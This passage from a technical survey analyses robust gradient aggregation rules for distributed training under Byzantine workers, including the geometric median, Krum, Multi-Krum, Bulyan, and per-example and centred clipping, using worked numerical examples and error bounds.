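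| Model and setting | Mean, no bad workers | Mean, under attack | Median, under attack | Trimmed mean, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2 of 40 workers bad | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional network, 1 of 10 workers bad | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |

For logistic regression, both rules recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. For the network, where each worker used a random tenth of its data at every step, the median still fell seven points short of clean training. Yin and colleagues did not run the robust rules without an attack, so we cannot tell how much of that gap came from the bad worker and how much from the median's inefficiency with only ten noisy vectors.

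They also tested a version with one round of communication, in which each worker trains its own model to the end and the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the models. With one worker in ten training on random labels, logistic regression reached 89.0% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for averaging the models and 91.8% with no bad worker. Their guarantee for this version covers only quadratic losses.

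Both attacks poison only the workers' data, which gives the attacker much less freedom than the theorems allow. The accuracies are therefore weak evidence about the √d bias.

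## Choosing by distance between whole gradients: geometric median, Krum and Multi-Krum

Coordinate-wise rules handle each of a gradient's d coordinates separately. The rules in this section instead treat each gradient as one point in d-dimensional space and compare the distances between points. Rotating the axes leaves distances unchanged, so rules that use only distances do not depend on the choice of axes. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients, Krum picks the one worker's gradient that is closest to its nearest neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages several gradients chosen this way.

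### The geometric median

The geometric median of g_1, …, g_n is the point y that minimises the sum of distances ‖g_1 − y‖ + … + ‖g_n − y‖. With squared distances, the minimiser would be the average. Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives

Σ_i (g_i − y)/‖g_i − y‖ = 0.

Each term is a vector of length 1 that points from y towards g_i, and at the geometric median these unit vectors sum to zero. If n ropes were tied to one ring and each pulled it with the same force towards one of the g_i, the ring would come to rest at the geometric median. The force does not depend on how far away the vector is, whereas for the average it grows with the distance. In one dimension the unit vectors are +1 and −1, and the condition gives the ordinary median.

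Solving the condition for y gives a weighted average of the g_i with weights proportional to 1/‖g_i − y‖, so the geometric median lies in the convex hull of the inputs. For (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), while the coordinate-wise median is the origin, which is outside the hull. The weights depend on y, so the server has to iterate. Weiszfeld's algorithm starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces it with the weighted average computed from the current weights. Each pass takes on the order of nd operations. *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation* (Minsker and Strawn, 2023) gives a stopping rule based on the unit vectors pointing from the current guess to the g_i. If these nearly cancel, an inequality in the paper bounds the distance from the guess to the exact answer. The geometric median is guaranteed to be unique unless all the vectors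 lie on one line.

The breakdown point is 1/2, and the ropes show why. Suppose at least a share 1 − α of the vectors lies within distance r of some point p, and y is at distance R > r from p. Seen from y, the whole ball of radius r lies within an angle of the direction to p whose sine is r/R. Each vector in the ball therefore pulls y towards p with force at least √(1 − r²/R²), while the others pull away with force at most 1 each. The pulls can cancel only if (1 − α)·√(1 − r²/R²) ≤ α, which rearranges to

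R ≤ r·(1 − α)/√(1 − 2α).

*Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) bases its analysis on this lemma. The factor is 1.006 when 10% of the vectors are outside the ball, 1.34 at 40% and 3.6 at 49%, and it becomes infinite at 50%.

To find the influence of one vector, put a share ε of the mass at z. The condition becomes

(1 − ε)·E[(X − y)/‖X − y‖] + ε·u = 0,

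where u is the unit vector from y towards z. Let X be normal with standard deviation σ in every direction and d large. A typical X then lies about σ√d from the centre m, and a small shift Δ of y is almost perpendicular to X − m. The shift therefore changes the expectation by about −Δ/(σ√d), and balancing this against ε·u gives Δ ≈ ε·σ√d·u. Hence

IF(z; geometric median, F) ≈ σ√d · (z − m)/‖z − m‖.

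The factor σ√d stands for 1/E[1/‖X − m‖]. *On the distance between mean and geometric median in high dimensions* (Schwank and Drton, 2025) gives an exact identity for the gap between the mean and the geometric median that contains the same quantity. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the matching result for samples, an expansion whose leading term is an average of unit vectors.

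The influence has the same size in every direction and at every distance. It is bounded, but the bound grows with the number of parameters. For a million parameters it is 1,000σ, compared with 1,250σ for the coordinate-wise median.

The same argument covers a larger share of bad vectors. If y has moved a distance δσ√d from the honest mean, an honest vector pulls it back with an average force of δ/√(1 + δ²). Balancing the total honest pull, (1 − ε)·δ/√(1 + δ²), against the bad vectors' pull, ε, gives δ = ε/√(1 − 2ε). Ten bad vectors among 100 can shift the geometric median by 0.112σ√d, a little less than the coordinate-wise median's 0.14σ√d. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) states more generally that, for normal data, corrupting a share ε can move the geometric median by order ε√d.

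On clean data the geometric median is much more efficient than the coordinate-wise median. For spherical normal data in many dimensions, its variance approaches that of the mean, a result that Schwank and Drton attribute to a 1983 paper by Brown. Its efficiency is therefore close to 100%, compared with 64% for the coordinate-wise median. This happens because all the vectors lie at nearly the same distance from the centre and so receive nearly equal weights.

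Skewed data also biases the geometric median less than the coordinate-wise median. Schwank and Drton prove that if each coordinate depends only on a fixed number of neighbouring coordinates, the geometric median differs from the mean by order 1/d per coordinate. For a million independent exponential coordinates with mean 1, their expansion gives a total distance from the mean of about 0.001, compared with 307 for the coordinate-wise median. Gradients may not satisfy this assumption. If every gradient were the same vector multiplied by a different random factor, all of them would lie on one line, and the geometric median would have the full bias of the one-dimensional median.

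### The geometric median of group averages

Chen and colleagues use median-of-means with k fixed groups, but take the geometric median of the group averages instead of the coordinate-wise median. Each worker computes its gradient on all its N examples at every step, and the set of Byzantine workers may change between steps.

For a smooth, strongly convex loss and 2f + 1 ≤ k ≤ n, the distance to the optimum shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches order √(dk/(nN)). When k is just above 2f, this error is of order √(df/(nN)), compared with √(d/(nN)) for averaging without bad workers. The theorem also requires each group to hold more than about d·log(nN/k) examples, which is many millions for a model with a million parameters.

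The bound grows with k. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since more groups tolerate more failures but give a larger error. For normal noise, the trade-off comes from the proof, which places the group averages in a ball and applies the lemma above. The lemma's error bound is never smaller than the ball's radius, even if only one group is bad. The calculation with δ is sharper. Suppose ten of 100 workers are bad and each falls into a different group. With 25 groups, 40% of the averages are bad, each clean average has half the noise of a single vector, and the shift is 0.45σ√d. With 100 groups of one, the shift is 0.11σ√d.

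Minsker and Strawn's results support the same conclusion for clean data. For several classes of heavy-tailed distributions, they bound the error by a constant times σ√(d/n) + σ√(k/n) when the variance is σ² in every direction. The number of groups k no longer multiplies the dimension d, so adding groups increases the bound only a little while k is smaller than d.

### Krum

Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, returns one of the n vectors it receives. Choosing the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others would not be robust, because two bad workers can control the choice. Suppose the honest values are 0, 1, 2, 3.5 and 4, one bad worker sends 1,000, and the other sends 168.4, the mean of all seven values. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so this method picks 168.4.

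A safer way is to find the n − f vectors that fit into the smallest space, but with n = 100 and f = 10 there are about 17 trillion subsets to compare. Krum keeps the idea of ignoring remote vectors without searching through subsets:

1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of vectors.
2. For each vector, add up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest others. This sum is its score.
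3. Return the vector with the lowest score. If there is a tie, return the one from the worker with the smallest identifier.

The proof relies on each vector's neighbour list having n − f − 2 entries, which leaves f + 1 other vectors outside it. For an honest vector, at least one of those outside must be honest, so even a bad neighbour is no farther away than some honest vector. This limits the scores of honest vectors. Krum can select a bad vector only if that vector's score is no higher than theirs, and its neighbour list must contain honest vectors, so it has to lie near them. The proof divides by n − 2f − 2, so it requires n > 2f + 2.

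Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's expected output points broadly in the direction of the true gradient g if ‖g‖ > η·σ√d, where

η² = 2·[n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1))/(n − 2f − 2)].

For n = 20 and f = 4, η is about 9.5, so the true gradient must be more than nine times as long as the noise in an honest vector. Larger batches make this condition easier to satisfy by reducing σ, but gradients shrink as training approaches a minimum. The convergence theorem therefore guarantees only that the parameters reach a region where the gradient is no longer than about η·σ√d.

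Krum also takes more computation than averaging, since 100 workers require 4,950 pairwise distances, each over all d coordinates. Its output is noisier too, because it returns one vector instead of an average. On clean normal data, the noise is about σ√d, ten times that of the mean of 100 vectors.

### Bounded output, sudden jumps

With the five honest values above and two bad workers, n = 7 and f = 2, which satisfies n > 2f + 2, and each score uses the three nearest other values. The table gives the scores when both bad workers send 10 and when both send 3.

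| Value | Score when the bad values are 10, 10 | Score when the bad values are 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.25 | 14 |
| 1 | 8.25 | 6 |
| 2 | **7.25** | 3 |
| 3.5 | 8.75 | **0.75** |
| 4 | 13.25 | 2.25 |
| Each bad value | 78.25 | 1.25 |

When the two bad values are both 10, Krum returns 2, close to the honest average of 2.1. When they are both 3, which is inside the honest range, Krum returns 3.5. This is an honest value near the upper end of the range, and Krum selects it because the nearby bad values lower its score. The plain mean of the seven values is 2.36, so Krum does worse than the mean against this attack.

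Krum's output can change abruptly. If both bad values move together from 10 towards the honest ones, Krum keeps returning 2 until they reach about 5.87. At 5.88 the value 4 has a score of 7.32, which is too high for Krum to select it, and at 5.86 its score is 7.17, which is low enough. A change of 0.02 in two inputs thus moves the output by 2, half the honest range. The median of the seven values does not jump, since it is 3.5 on both sides of the switch, but it is farther from the honest average than 2 is.

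Krum's output is therefore bounded but not stable. A small change in the inputs usually leaves the output unchanged, so the rate of change is zero, but where two scores are equal, the smallest change can swap one vector for another, and the rate is infinite. The jumps between real gradients are large. Two honest vectors with independent normal noise lie about σ√(2d) apart, or 1,414σ for a million parameters, and adding workers does not bring them closer. A single vector can cause such a jump by changing which vector Krum selects, whereas its effect on the coordinate-wise or geometric median shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

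### Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum averages m vectors. In the form that Blanchard and colleagues analysed, the server runs Krum, removes the selected vector from the list, and repeats until it has m vectors, which requires n − m > 2f + 2. A simpler version computes the scores once and averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether this version is robust, and Bareilles and colleagues proved in 2026 that it is, for any m up to n − f and any n > 2f.

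With m = n − f = 5, single-pass Multi-Krum discards both tens in the example and returns 2.1, the exact honest average. When the two Byzantine values are 3 instead of 10, it keeps 2, 3, 3, 3.5 and 4 and returns 3.1. Its error of 1.0 is smaller than Krum's 1.4 but still about four times that of the plain mean. Its output can also jump, but replacing one selected vector with another moves the average by only 1/m of the distance between them.

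### One coordinate can hide in a distance

A squared distance is a sum of d squared differences, so the same distance can come from small differences in every coordinate or a large difference in one. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, shows how an attacker can exploit this.

Suppose each coordinate of an honest gradient has standard deviation σ. Two honest vectors then differ by about σ√2 in a typical coordinate, so in d dimensions their squared distance is about 2dσ². If a bad worker sends the honest average with t added to one coordinate, its squared distance to an honest vector is about dσ² + t². The bad vector is therefore no farther from the honest vectors than they are from one another for any t up to σ√d, which is 1,000 standard deviations in a model with a million parameters.

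Bad workers gain a larger advantage if all f of them send the same vector, because the zero distances between the copies lower their scores. For n = 20 and f = 4, a bad vector's fourteen nearest neighbors are three copies of itself and eleven honest vectors, and it scores lower than a typical honest vector if t is below about 1.24σ√d. The geometric median has a milder form of the same weakness. At 10% contamination it can shift by up to 0.112σ√d, and the whole shift can fall on one coordinate, where it equals 112σ for a million parameters. The coordinate-wise median limits the shift in each coordinate to 0.14σ but lets all of them shift at once.

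El Mhamdi and colleagues propose Bulyan, which compares both whole gradients and individual coordinates. It first runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time moving the chosen gradient to a selected set, until the set has n − 2f gradients. Then, in each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it. A gradient with one extreme coordinate may be selected, but the extreme value is far from that coordinate's median, so the average excludes it.

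Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3. With 20 workers it tolerates four bad ones, selects twelve vectors, and averages only four values in each coordinate. With 100 workers it tolerates 24, compared with 48 for Krum. The computation is still of order n²d. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that an attacker can shift one coordinate by at most order σ/√d, where σ is the deviation of a whole vector. In the notation used here, that is order σ, comparable to the honest spread in that coordinate. The guarantee still allows a shift of order σ in every coordinate at once, for a total of order σ√d.

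### Bounds on the robustness coefficient

For the geometric median, the triangle inequality gives an upper bound on κ*, the worst-case squared error relative to the honest variance. Let ḡ be the honest average and D the distance from it to the geometric median y. The sum of distances to y is at most the sum of distances to ḡ. Moving from ḡ to y brings each bad vector closer by at most D, and for an honest vector at distance h_i from ḡ it increases the distance by at least D − 2h_i. Hence (n − 2f)·D ≤ 2·Σh_i, and so

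κ*(geometric median) ≤ 4·((n − f)/(n − 2f))².

Allouah and colleagues list the same expression without its constant. For n = 20 and f = 4 it equals 7.1.

Bareilles and colleagues use a similar argument for Krum, counting n − f − 1 others in each score instead of n − f − 2 and dividing the sum by n − f. Write V for the honest variance. The average squared distance between members of the honest set is 2V, so the lowest score is at most 2V. The n − f vectors nearest to the winner, itself included, share at least n − 2f members with the honest set. Averaged over these shared members, the squared distance to the winner is at most 2V·(n − f)/(n − 2f), and the squared distance to the honest average is at most V·(n − f)/(n − 2f). By the triangle inequality,

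κ*(Krum) ≤ (√2 + 1)²·(n − f)/(n − 2f).

This gives 7.8 for n = 20 and f = 4, a small improvement on the earlier value of 8.

For the lower bound, Bareilles and colleagues place nine of the 20 vectors at a unit vector e and eleven at 0. A vector at 0 has more close neighbours, so Krum returns 0. If four of the zeros are the bad vectors, the honest set is nine copies of e and seven zeros, with average (9/16)·e and variance (9/16)·(7/16). The squared error divided by the variance is then 9/7, or about 1.29. The general formula for even n is (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2). The bound also applies to the geometric median, which is 0 here because a strict majority of the vectors is at 0.

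Multi-Krum with m = n − f withstands this arrangement better, so the construction for it has three positions. Four vectors are at −e, twelve at 0, and four at a point just short of +e. The vectors at −e have slightly higher scores than those near +e, so Multi-Krum discards them and returns about e/4. If the vectors near +e are the bad ones, the honest average is −e/4. The error is twice what it would have been if the rule had returned 0, so its square is four times as large, and the bound is 4f/(n − 2f) for n > 3f. The upper bound is

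κ*(Multi-Krum) ≤ (√(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f))²/(n − 2f).

| Rule, with n = 20 and f = 4 | Vectors in the output | Lower bound on κ* | Upper bound on κ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | all 20, weighted | 1.29 | 7.1 |
| Krum | 1 | 1.29 | 7.8 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 16 | 16 | 1.33 | 4.4 |

All three lower bounds are about four times the limit of 0.33 that applies to every rule. They apply to honest gradients in tight clusters, a harder case than normal noise. When a fifth of the vectors are bad, the geometric median's error on normal data is 0.26σ√d by the calculation with δ, a ratio of only 0.07.

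The bounds also do not show that Multi-Krum is better than Krum. Multi-Krum's upper bound always exceeds n/(n − 2f), which is larger than Krum's lower bound for every n and f. Averaging a few vectors does not improve the upper bound. For n = 20 and f = 4, it is the same as Krum's until m reaches 10. The upper bound is also loose for small f. With f = 0, Multi-Krum averages all n vectors and makes no error, but the bound is 1. With one bad worker among 100, κ* is between 0.04 and 1.33, so it remains open whether Multi-Krum's worst-case error disappears as the contamination fraction shrinks. Krum's worst-case error does not, since its lower bound in that case is 0.98.

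Values of κ from other work are not always directly comparable with these. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) defines its coefficient with distances instead of squared distances, so its values are on a different scale. It uses Krum and the geometric median in a training method that divides the aggregate by its length, so attackers can affect the direction of a step but not its size.

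The case for Multi-Krum over Krum is therefore mainly empirical. Bareilles and colleagues cite several comparisons, including one in the original Krum work, in which Multi-Krum trained faster and withstood attacks better. The faster training, at least, is expected from averaging many honest vectors instead of keeping one.

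## Clipping each example's gradient: a bound on what one example can do

The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum compare the gradients in a batch with one another. Per-example clipping instead shortens each long gradient separately, without changing its direction, and the server then takes a plain average of the results.

### The clipping operator and Huber's function

The clipping operator with threshold c is

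clip_c(g) = g · min(1, c/‖g‖).

Clipping replaces the gradient g with the closest point to g in the ball of radius c around the origin. For a single number, this is clamp(g, −c, c).

The same function appears in robust statistics as the derivative of the Huber loss. For a vector v, that loss is

ρ_c(v) = ‖v‖²/2 if ‖v‖ ≤ c, and c‖v‖ − c²/2 otherwise.

The gradient is v on the first branch and c·v/‖v‖ on the second, which is exactly clip_c(v). Avella Medina, Bradshaw and Loh (2023), in *Differentially private inference via noisy optimization*, call clip_c by its classical name, the multivariate Huber function. Statisticians write ψ for the derivative of a loss. For squared loss, ψ(v) = v, which grows without limit. Huber's ψ also equals v until ‖v‖ reaches c, and beyond that its length stays at c.

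The party that computes the average has to do the clipping, because a Byzantine worker will not shorten its own vector. A server that receives one averaged gradient per worker can therefore limit how much each worker contributes to the aggregate, but it cannot limit how much each example contributes to a worker's average.

### What one vector can do in one step

Replacing one gradient g with another, g′, changes the average of the clipped gradients by (clip_c(g′) − clip_c(g))/n. Both clipped gradients have length at most c, so the average moves by at most 2c/n. Clipping also never increases the distance between two vectors, so the average moves by at most ‖g′ − g‖/n. A small change in one input therefore causes a small change in the output, whereas Krum's output can jump from one input vector to another.

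The influence function at fixed parameters follows from linearity, as it did for the mean:

IF(z) = clip_c(z) − E[clip_c(g)].

The influence of one example on the clipped mean has length at most c + m, where m is the length of the honest clipped mean, E[clip_c(g)]. The vector with the largest influence points directly against that mean. In the running example, five honest workers send 0.8 to 1.2 and the server clips at c = 1.2, which leaves all five unchanged. If a sixth worker sends 100, the server clips it to 1.2 and the average becomes 1.03. If the sixth worker sends −100, the server clips it to −1.2 and the average falls to 0.63. This shift of 0.37 is (c + m)/6 with m = 1. The median would move by only 0.05 in either direction.

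Many training programs clip the average gradient of the batch instead of each example's gradient. This limits the length of the step but does little to limit one example's influence on it. Suppose 99 gradients equal (1, 0) and one equals (0, −10,000). Their average is (0.99, −100), and clipping it to length 1 gives about (0.01, −1), so the one bad example almost entirely determines the step's direction. Clipping each gradient to length 1 before averaging gives (0.99, −0.01). With clipping threshold c and batch size n, replacing one example can move a clipped average by up to 2c, however large the batch is, but can move an average of clipped gradients by at most 2c/n.

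### What a fraction of the vectors can do in one step

Suppose a share ε of the vectors is bad and all of them point against the honest clipped mean with length at least c. Along the honest direction, the average is then

(1 − ε)·m − ε·c.

This is negative, so the step goes backwards, when ε exceeds m/(c + m). If the honest gradients all agree and are at least as long as c, then m = c and the attacker needs more than half of the vectors. Near a minimum the honest gradients largely cancel, so m is small. With c = 1, 9.1% of the vectors is enough at m = 0.1, and 1% is enough at m = 0.01. The share of bad vectors that clipping tolerates therefore shrinks as training converges.

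Lowering the threshold c does not necessarily help. Suppose each honest gradient is the true gradient g plus normal noise of standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates, where d is large and g is much shorter than the typical noise length σ√d. If c is well below σ√d, clipping scales nearly every gradient by about c/(σ√d), so m ≈ c‖g‖/(σ√d). The fraction of vectors needed to reverse the step, m/(c + m), is then about ‖g‖/(σ√d + ‖g‖), which does not depend on c. With a million parameters and a true gradient of length 10σ, that fraction is about 1%.

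By the classical definition, clipping never breaks down, because its output has length at most c even if every vector is bad. The same is true of a rule that always outputs zero. The usual limit of 1/2 does not apply to either rule, because shifting all the inputs by the same vector does not shift the output by that vector. The robustness coefficient κ* of the clipped mean, however, is infinite, as it is for the plain mean. If all the honest vectors are identical, their variance is zero, but a single bad vector can still move the clipped average, so the ratio of error to variance is infinite.

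### Where clipped training settles

The limit on a single step matters because of its effect on the trained parameters. With clipping, the parameters have no reason to move, on average, once they reach a point θ_c where

E[clip_c(∇ℓ(θ_c; z))] = 0.

An estimator that solves an equation of this form is called a generalised M-estimator. An ordinary M-estimator minimises a sum of losses, and setting the derivative of that sum to zero gives an equation of this form.

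The end of training is only approximately a root of this equation. Each update subtracts η times a clipped average, so the mean of the clipped averages over T steps is exactly (θ_0 − θ_T)/(ηT), which shows how good the approximation is. If the parameters end 5 units from where they started after 10,000 steps with η = 0.1, that mean has length 0.005. *When Momentum Helps Polyak-Ruppert Averaging* (Suvorikova, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) proves a sharper result for unclipped training on a quadratic loss with independent noise. The average of the parameters visited by gradient descent differs from the exact minimiser on the same examples only by the inverse of the curvature matrix times (θ_0 − θ_T)/(ηT). Clipping makes the problem non-linear, so this result does not carry over exactly. A model that stops training early may also be far from any root.

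To find the influence of one example, put a share ε of the data at z_0 and let the root move to θ_ε:

(1 − ε)·E[clip_c(∇ℓ(θ_ε; z))] + ε·clip_c(∇ℓ(θ_ε; z_0)) = 0.

Differentiate at ε = 0. The expectation is zero at θ_c, so two terms remain. One is M times the derivative of θ_ε, where M is the matrix of derivatives of E[clip_c(∇ℓ(θ; z))] with respect to θ. The other is the clipped gradient of the new example. Hence

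IF(z_0) = −M⁻¹ · clip_c(∇ℓ(θ_c; z_0)).

*Privacy-Preserving Parametric Inference* (Avella-Medina, 2019) gives the general influence function formula for M-estimators, with the minus sign inside the definition of M. The clipped gradient has length at most c, so the gross-error sensitivity is at most c divided by the smallest singular value of M. If that singular value is 0.1 and c = 1, the bound is 10, and 1% of bad examples can move the parameters by up to roughly 0.1.

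The formula needs an invertible M. Let H_z be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on example z. An example whose gradient g is shorter than c contributes H_z to M. An example whose gradient is longer contributes

(c/‖g‖)·(I − uuᵀ)·H_z, with u = g/‖g‖.

Clipping therefore scales down the curvature from such an example and removes it entirely along the example's own gradient. If too few examples remain unclipped, M can become singular. For example, with one parameter, squared loss, c = 1, and half the data at −10 and half at 10, the clipped gradients are +1 and −1 for every θ between −9 and 9. They cancel, so every such θ is a root and M = 0.

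Avella-Medina assumes that M is positive definite, with eigenvalues bounded away from zero for every dataset that might occur. In linear regression, this means the inputs must span all directions. The loss of a large neural network is often flat in some directions, which makes M singular. The formula then gives no finite influence, although each step is still bounded.

When M is invertible, lowering the threshold again eventually stops reducing the influence of one example. Suppose each gradient is the true gradient plus normal noise, and all examples share one curvature matrix H. If c is well below σ√d, then M ≈ (c/(σ√d))·H, and c cancels between M⁻¹ and the clipped gradient. A bad gradient in direction u then has influence of size σ√d·‖H⁻¹u‖. This influence is H⁻¹ applied to the influence of the geometric median, which also depends only on the directions of distant vectors.

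### Why clipping usually corresponds to no loss function

Clipping a gradient multiplies it by a positive number, so each example still pulls the parameters in a direction that reduces its own loss. But the clipped gradient is usually not the gradient of any function. A smooth function has a symmetric matrix of second derivatives. For an example whose gradient is shortened by clipping, that matrix would be (c/‖g‖)·(I − uuᵀ)·H_z, where u = g/‖g‖, which is symmetric only if g is an eigenvector of H_z.

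The loss (θ_1² + 4θ_2²)/2 has gradient (1, 4) at the point (1, 1). With c = 1, the Jacobian of the clipped gradient at that point has off-diagonal entries −0.23 and −0.06. These would be equal if the clipped gradient were the gradient of some loss function, so it is not.

The condition holds in some simple models. For squared distance to a data point, H_z is the identity, so every vector is an eigenvector. In linear and logistic regression, one example's gradient and curvature both lie along its input x. For these regression models, Avella Medina and colleagues cite a result that the clipped estimator minimises a Huber-like version of the original loss.

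Outside such models, standard theorems about minimisers of a loss do not apply. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Robust Sparse Gradient Methods for Regression Under Heavy-Tailed Designs*, face the same difficulty with median-of-means gradients, so they have to analyse the sequence of parameter values that the algorithm visits. Those values depend on the same data that the algorithm uses for the next gradient, which complicates the proof. Fresh data at every step would remove the dependence but leave only about n/T examples per step. Zhou and colleagues therefore reuse the data in the early steps and use fresh batches only in the last, shorter phase.

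### The same bound as protection and as bias

Suppose 90% of the data points are at 0 and 10% are at 10, the loss is (θ − x)²/2, and c = 1. The gradient for a point x is θ − x. Near the solution, a point at 0 contributes θ, and a point at 10 contributes −1 after clipping. Setting the average clipped gradient to zero gives 0.9θ − 0.1 = 0, so the estimate is about 0.11, while the mean is 1.

If the tenth of the data at 10 is corrupt, the right answer is 0 and clipping cuts the error from 1 to 0.11. Moving the corrupt points from 10 to a million would not change the clipped estimate. If those points are genuine, the right answer is 1 and clipping introduces an error of 0.89. The data are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can determine which one holds.

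In the example, the honest clipped mean has length m = θ at any θ between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1, the bad points reverse the step when m/(c + m) is below 0.1, which happens when θ is below 0.11. Above 0.11, the honest points set the step's direction. Training therefore settles at about θ = 0.11, and in general where m = εc/(1 − ε), the point at which the bad vectors can just balance the honest ones.

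At 49% bad points, the estimate is 0.96. At 50%, every θ from 1 to 9 is a root, and at 51% the estimate is 9.04. The breakdown point of this location estimate is 1/2, but it can be lower for other losses. If the honest clipped mean never exceeds some fixed length however far θ moves in a given direction, bad vectors can push θ arbitrarily far in that direction once ε·c outweighs the honest mean.

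Clipping can cause bias even when no data is corrupt. In logistic regression, the model predicts that y = 1 with probability p, and the gradient is (p − y)·x. Suppose every example has the same input x, of length 2, and the true probability that y = 1 is 0.9. At the true parameters, 90% of the gradients have length 0.2 and the other 10% have length 1.8 and point the opposite way, so they cancel. Clipping at 1 shortens only the long gradients, which come from examples with the less likely label, y = 0. The average gradient then has length 0.08, and training raises p until it settles at 0.944, which makes the model overconfident.

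Avella Medina and colleagues found this bias in simulations with four parameters, c = 1 and 400 repetitions at each sample size. In logistic regression, the clipped estimates were biased upward, and the bias did not shrink as the sample grew. In linear regression with symmetric errors, clipping caused no such bias, because a gradient and its negative are equally likely and clipping shortens both by the same amount.

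### Large residuals and extreme inputs

A regression model can also limit the effect of large errors through its loss function. If r = y − ⟨x, θ⟩ is the residual, the Huber loss ρ_c(r) has gradient −clamp(r, −c, c)·x. Its length is at most c‖x‖, which is unbounded if the inputs are. An input of length 100 with a residual of 0.5 gives a gradient of length 50. Statisticians call such an extreme input a leverage point. Per-example clipping limits the length of the whole gradient, so the same example contributes a vector of length c.

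Zhou and colleagues show where extreme inputs do the most damage. For squared loss, if θ* is the true parameter and e the noise in y, one example's gradient is

x·xᵀ(θ − θ*) − e·x.

Far from θ*, the first term dominates and grows with the square of the input's length, so extreme inputs can distort the direction of descent. Close to θ*, the first term shrinks and the noise term determines the final accuracy. A Huber loss limits the effect of large residuals, but a few extreme inputs can still distort the gradient.

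Mallows weights are an alternative to clipping that avoids the bias in logistic regression. They multiply each example's loss by a weight that depends only on its input, such as min(1, 2/‖x‖²). In the logistic example with ‖x‖ = 2, the weight is 0.5 and the two gradient lengths become 0.1 and 0.9. The gradients still average to zero at the true parameters, because the weight is the same whether y is 0 or 1. Since |p − y| is less than 1, the weighted gradient is never longer than √2 and needs no clipping. Avella Medina and colleagues found no lasting bias with these weights in either kind of regression.

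For linear regression, Avella-Medina combines input weights w(x) with a Huber loss. The gross-error sensitivity is then at most c·K divided by the smallest eigenvalue of M, where K is the largest possible length of x·w(x). This method needs a clear distinction between inputs and residuals, whereas per-example clipping needs only the gradient and so applies to any model.

### Centred clipping

Clipping around the origin works poorly when the honest mean is far from the origin, as the sixth worker's −100 showed. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed clipping the differences from a current guess v instead:

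v ← v + (1/n)·Σ_i clip_τ(g_i − v).

Here τ is the clipping threshold for the differences. Ordinary per-example clipping is one such step from v = 0 with τ = c. By default, centred clipping also takes one step, but it starts from the aggregate of the previous training step.

The update is a step of gradient descent, with step size 1, on the Huber loss (1/n)·Σ_i ρ_τ(g_i − v), whose gradient with respect to v is −(1/n)·Σ_i clip_τ(g_i − v). This loss is convex and its gradient changes no faster than v does, so repeated steps never increase the loss and approach a minimum. When τ is very large, the minimizer is the mean. As τ shrinks to zero, every difference has the same length after clipping, and the minimizer becomes the geometric median.

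Suppose τ = 0.2, the starting point is v = 1, and the data are five values from 0.8 to 1.2 and a sixth value of 100. The first update moves v to 1.033, and further updates bring it close to 1.05. If the sixth value is −100 instead, v approaches 0.95. The error is 0.05 in both cases, compared with up to 0.37 when clipping around zero.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, if at most a tenth of the vectors are bad, the expected squared error after l steps is at most

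3·(9.7ε)^l · (initial squared error) + 4000·ε·ρ²,

where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. The constants are very loose. At ε = 0.1 each step cuts the first term by only 3%, and the second term is 400ρ². Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise them. In an experiment with no attacker, they trained 16 workers on MNIST data in which each class was half as common as the one before. Rules based on the median or geometric median reached only about 75% accuracy, the share of the two largest classes, while centred clipping and the trimmed mean had no such ceiling. The example with a genuine tenth of the data at 10 suggests why. The median returns 0 there and ignores the minority completely, while clipping limits its influence without removing it.

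A fixed threshold τ cannot give a finite κ*. If the n − f honest vectors are identical and the f bad ones are far away, the honest vectors have zero variance but the minimum still lies fτ/(n − f) from them, so the threshold has to shrink when the honest vectors agree.

The best possible threshold shows how much such a rule could achieve. Let D be the distance from the minimum v to the honest average, V the honest variance, h = n − f, and a_i the distance from v to honest vector i. At the minimum the clipped differences sum to zero. Hence h·D is at most the total length that clipping removes from the honest differences, plus fτ for the bad vectors. Clipping removes max(a_i − τ, 0) from honest difference i, which is never more than a_i²/(4τ), so

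h·D ≤ Σ a_i²/(4τ) + fτ.

Setting τ² = Σ a_i²/(4f) makes the right side √(f·Σ a_i²). Since Σ a_i² = h(V + D²), squaring gives hD² ≤ f(V + D²), and therefore D² ≤ V·f/(n − 2f). The factor f/(n − 2f) equals the lower limit on κ* for every aggregation rule. But this τ depends on which vectors are honest.

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) proposes a rule based on the Huber estimator and centred clipping. It lists a coefficient of 2f/(n − 3f) for the rule, which requires f < n/3. For n = 20 and f = 4, the coefficient is 1.0. This is three times the limit of 0.33 but below the proven lower bounds of 1.29 for Krum and the geometric median and 1.33 for Multi-Krum, so the Huber rule has a better worst case than all three here. With one bad vector among 100, the coefficient is 0.021, about twice the limit of 0.010, while Krum's κ* is at least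 0.98.

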